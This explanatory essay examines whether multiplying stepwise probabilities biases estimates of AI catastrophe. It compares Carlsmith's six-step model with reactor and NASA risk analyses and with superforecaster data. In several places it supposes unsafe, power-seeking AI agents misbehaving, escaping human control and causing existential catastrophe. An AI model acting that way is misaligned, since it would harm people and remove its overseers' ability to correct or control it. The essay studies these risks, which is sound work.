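Suppose each of six figures is too low by the same modest amount, so that the true value is 1.2 times as high. The product is then too low by a factor of 1.2<sup>6</sup>, which is about three. If each figure is too high by a factor of 1.2, the product is about three times too high. For Carlsmith's estimate, this means a range from 1.7% to about 15%. (The top is really 13.5%, because a step at 95% can't rise by a fifth.)

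The errors have to be in the same direction to do this. If each were equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others, they would mostly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. The chance of all six being in the same direction would be only one in 32.

But Carlsmith supplied all six figures himself, so his general outlook could bias them all in the same direction. He names two possible influences. He discusses AI risk mostly with people who worry about it, which could make his figures too high. He also tried to allow for his sense that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, which could have made them too low.

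Yudkowsky's point that middling probabilities make the product of several steps too low holds if the true probabilities are high. Six steps with a 95% chance each have a 74% chance of all happening, but a forecaster who is afraid to go above 80% for any step will get 26%. If a true probability is very low, the same habit makes the product too high. A forecaster who never goes below 20% will overstate a step with a 2% chance tenfold. The superforecasters gave humanity's loss of power a 5% chance. If the right figure is one in 1,000, they overstated the risk, even with six steps.

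To see whether the number of steps mattered, Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version: agents become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. He already knew his first answer and tried to make the two versions agree, so the result is not reassuring in the way a different person's estimate would be.

Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about the steps makes a low overall risk more likely than people expect. Multiplying many uncertain probabilities gives a low result if any one of them is low. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds. The average for each step is 50%, and the average product is 1.6%. The product exceeds 50% only if all six probabilities are 90%, which has a 1 in 64 chance. In the middle case, with three high and three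 low, the risk is 0.07%.

This helps explain how a world could be much safer than an average estimate suggests. It doesn't lower the average, which is the number to use for the overall chance of a catastrophe. The example also assumes that the six true probabilities are unrelated. If they are all high or all low together, the average product is 27%, and half the possible worlds are very dangerous.

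### How AI steps differ from component failures

Engineers build a reactor's cooling trains to prevent accidents, and they can test each one. Carlsmith's first two steps are not failures, because people are trying to build capable agents and will continue if it is profitable. Only the third, fourth and fifth steps resemble the failure of a safety barrier, and even these involve the decisions of companies and governments as well as technical problems.

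The large errors from redundancy could still affect the estimate for a single step. For example, an analyst might put the fourth step at one in 1,000 by multiplying the miss rates of three safeguards that share a blind spot. Carlsmith instead judged each step as a whole.

A stepwise estimate of AI catastrophe has no equivalent of a pump's maintenance record. Rasmussen's team used judgment where failure records were insufficient, but in the AI estimate every figure is a judgment. Most of the steps can happen only once, so a forecaster who assigns a 40% probability to the permanent loss of human control won't have repeated outcomes to learn from.

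Near misses could help estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, as precursors did for reactors. But a reactor analyst who knew that one cooling train had failed could look up how often the next one failed too. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a group of misbehaving AI agents goes on to do much greater damage.

It would also be a mistake to multiply Carlsmith's estimate by a correction factor from engineering. The fourfold gap between WASH-1400 and the world's reactor accidents would turn 5% into 20%. NASA's margins for new rockets would give anything from 5% to 50%, and the worst Shuttle estimates would give more than 100%. These ratios come from particular machines whose designers had overlooked certain hazards. They show that competent analysts can badly underestimate a risk, which is a reason for wider ranges, but they don't show which of Carlsmith's six figures is too low.

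### Do stepwise estimates usually come out too low?

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities is not a fallacy in itself. If the figures are right, the product is the correct probability that every step happens, however many steps there are. Forecasters can go wrong by supplying poor figures or by treating optional steps as necessary. Carlsmith adds that an argument with few steps can hide how many separate things have to happen. People also tend to find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy, and splitting the story into steps is a good way to catch it.

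There is little evidence about which error is more common. Yudkowsky gives one political forecast and one estimate about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The cryonics estimate came from the software engineer Jeff Kaufman, who multiplied a long list of probabilities and concluded that cryonics would probably fail. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that one route to success was far more likely than any other. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

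A commenter on the exchange defended part of the criticism. Kaufman had given only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, cryonics might have become a large and successful business, which would make most of the later problems less likely too. Adjusting some 30 separate figures for a surprise like that would be very hard. But another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who said that the best forecasters there broke questions into steps all the time. This account and the story about Silver are both only anecdotes.

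The superforecasters' answers on AI look like better evidence. Their median estimates for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but when asked directly about all six together, they gave 1%, about five times as much. Good Judgment also asked them whether the two methods gave different answers.

The gap between the direct and stepwise estimates doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. If three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%, their own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. People may also round a very small chance up to 1% when they answer directly. And if the two methods do disagree, the direct answer might be the less accurate one.

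The superforecasters' estimates also changed with the wording. They gave agents with Carlsmith's three properties an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, but gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, only 40%. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but wonders whether they differ enough to explain the gap. If changing the definition used in the first step can change its probability by a factor of two, the choice of definition matters about as much as many of the corrections in dispute.

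*Multiple stages of fallacy* sides with Yudkowsky, with 75% confidence, but reports no good evidence that multiplied estimates are too low in general. Someone could look for such evidence by taking many events whose outcomes are now known and comparing earlier stepwise forecasts of them with earlier direct forecasts.

Adding up many routes to disaster can inflate a risk estimate in a similar way. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, the chance of at least one occurring is about 5%. A forecaster who is uneasy about going below 5% for any route, and so assigns 5% to each, will get about 40%. Harms gives an example with years instead of routes. If someone thinks a 99% chance of surviving superhuman AI sounds reasonable for each of the next hundred years, the implied chance of disaster within the century is 63%. NASA's Apollo analysts made the same kind of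 error with their cautious figures for subsystems.

Some critics of Carlsmith's method would prefer to start from survival and list everything that has to go right. This is useful because it draws attention to the many companies and governments that would all have to avoid releasing a dangerous system. But middling probabilities for each step would then push the estimated risk up. A forecaster who gets 5% from one version and 60% from the other knows that at least some of the figures are wrong, and can look for the steps where the two versions disagree.
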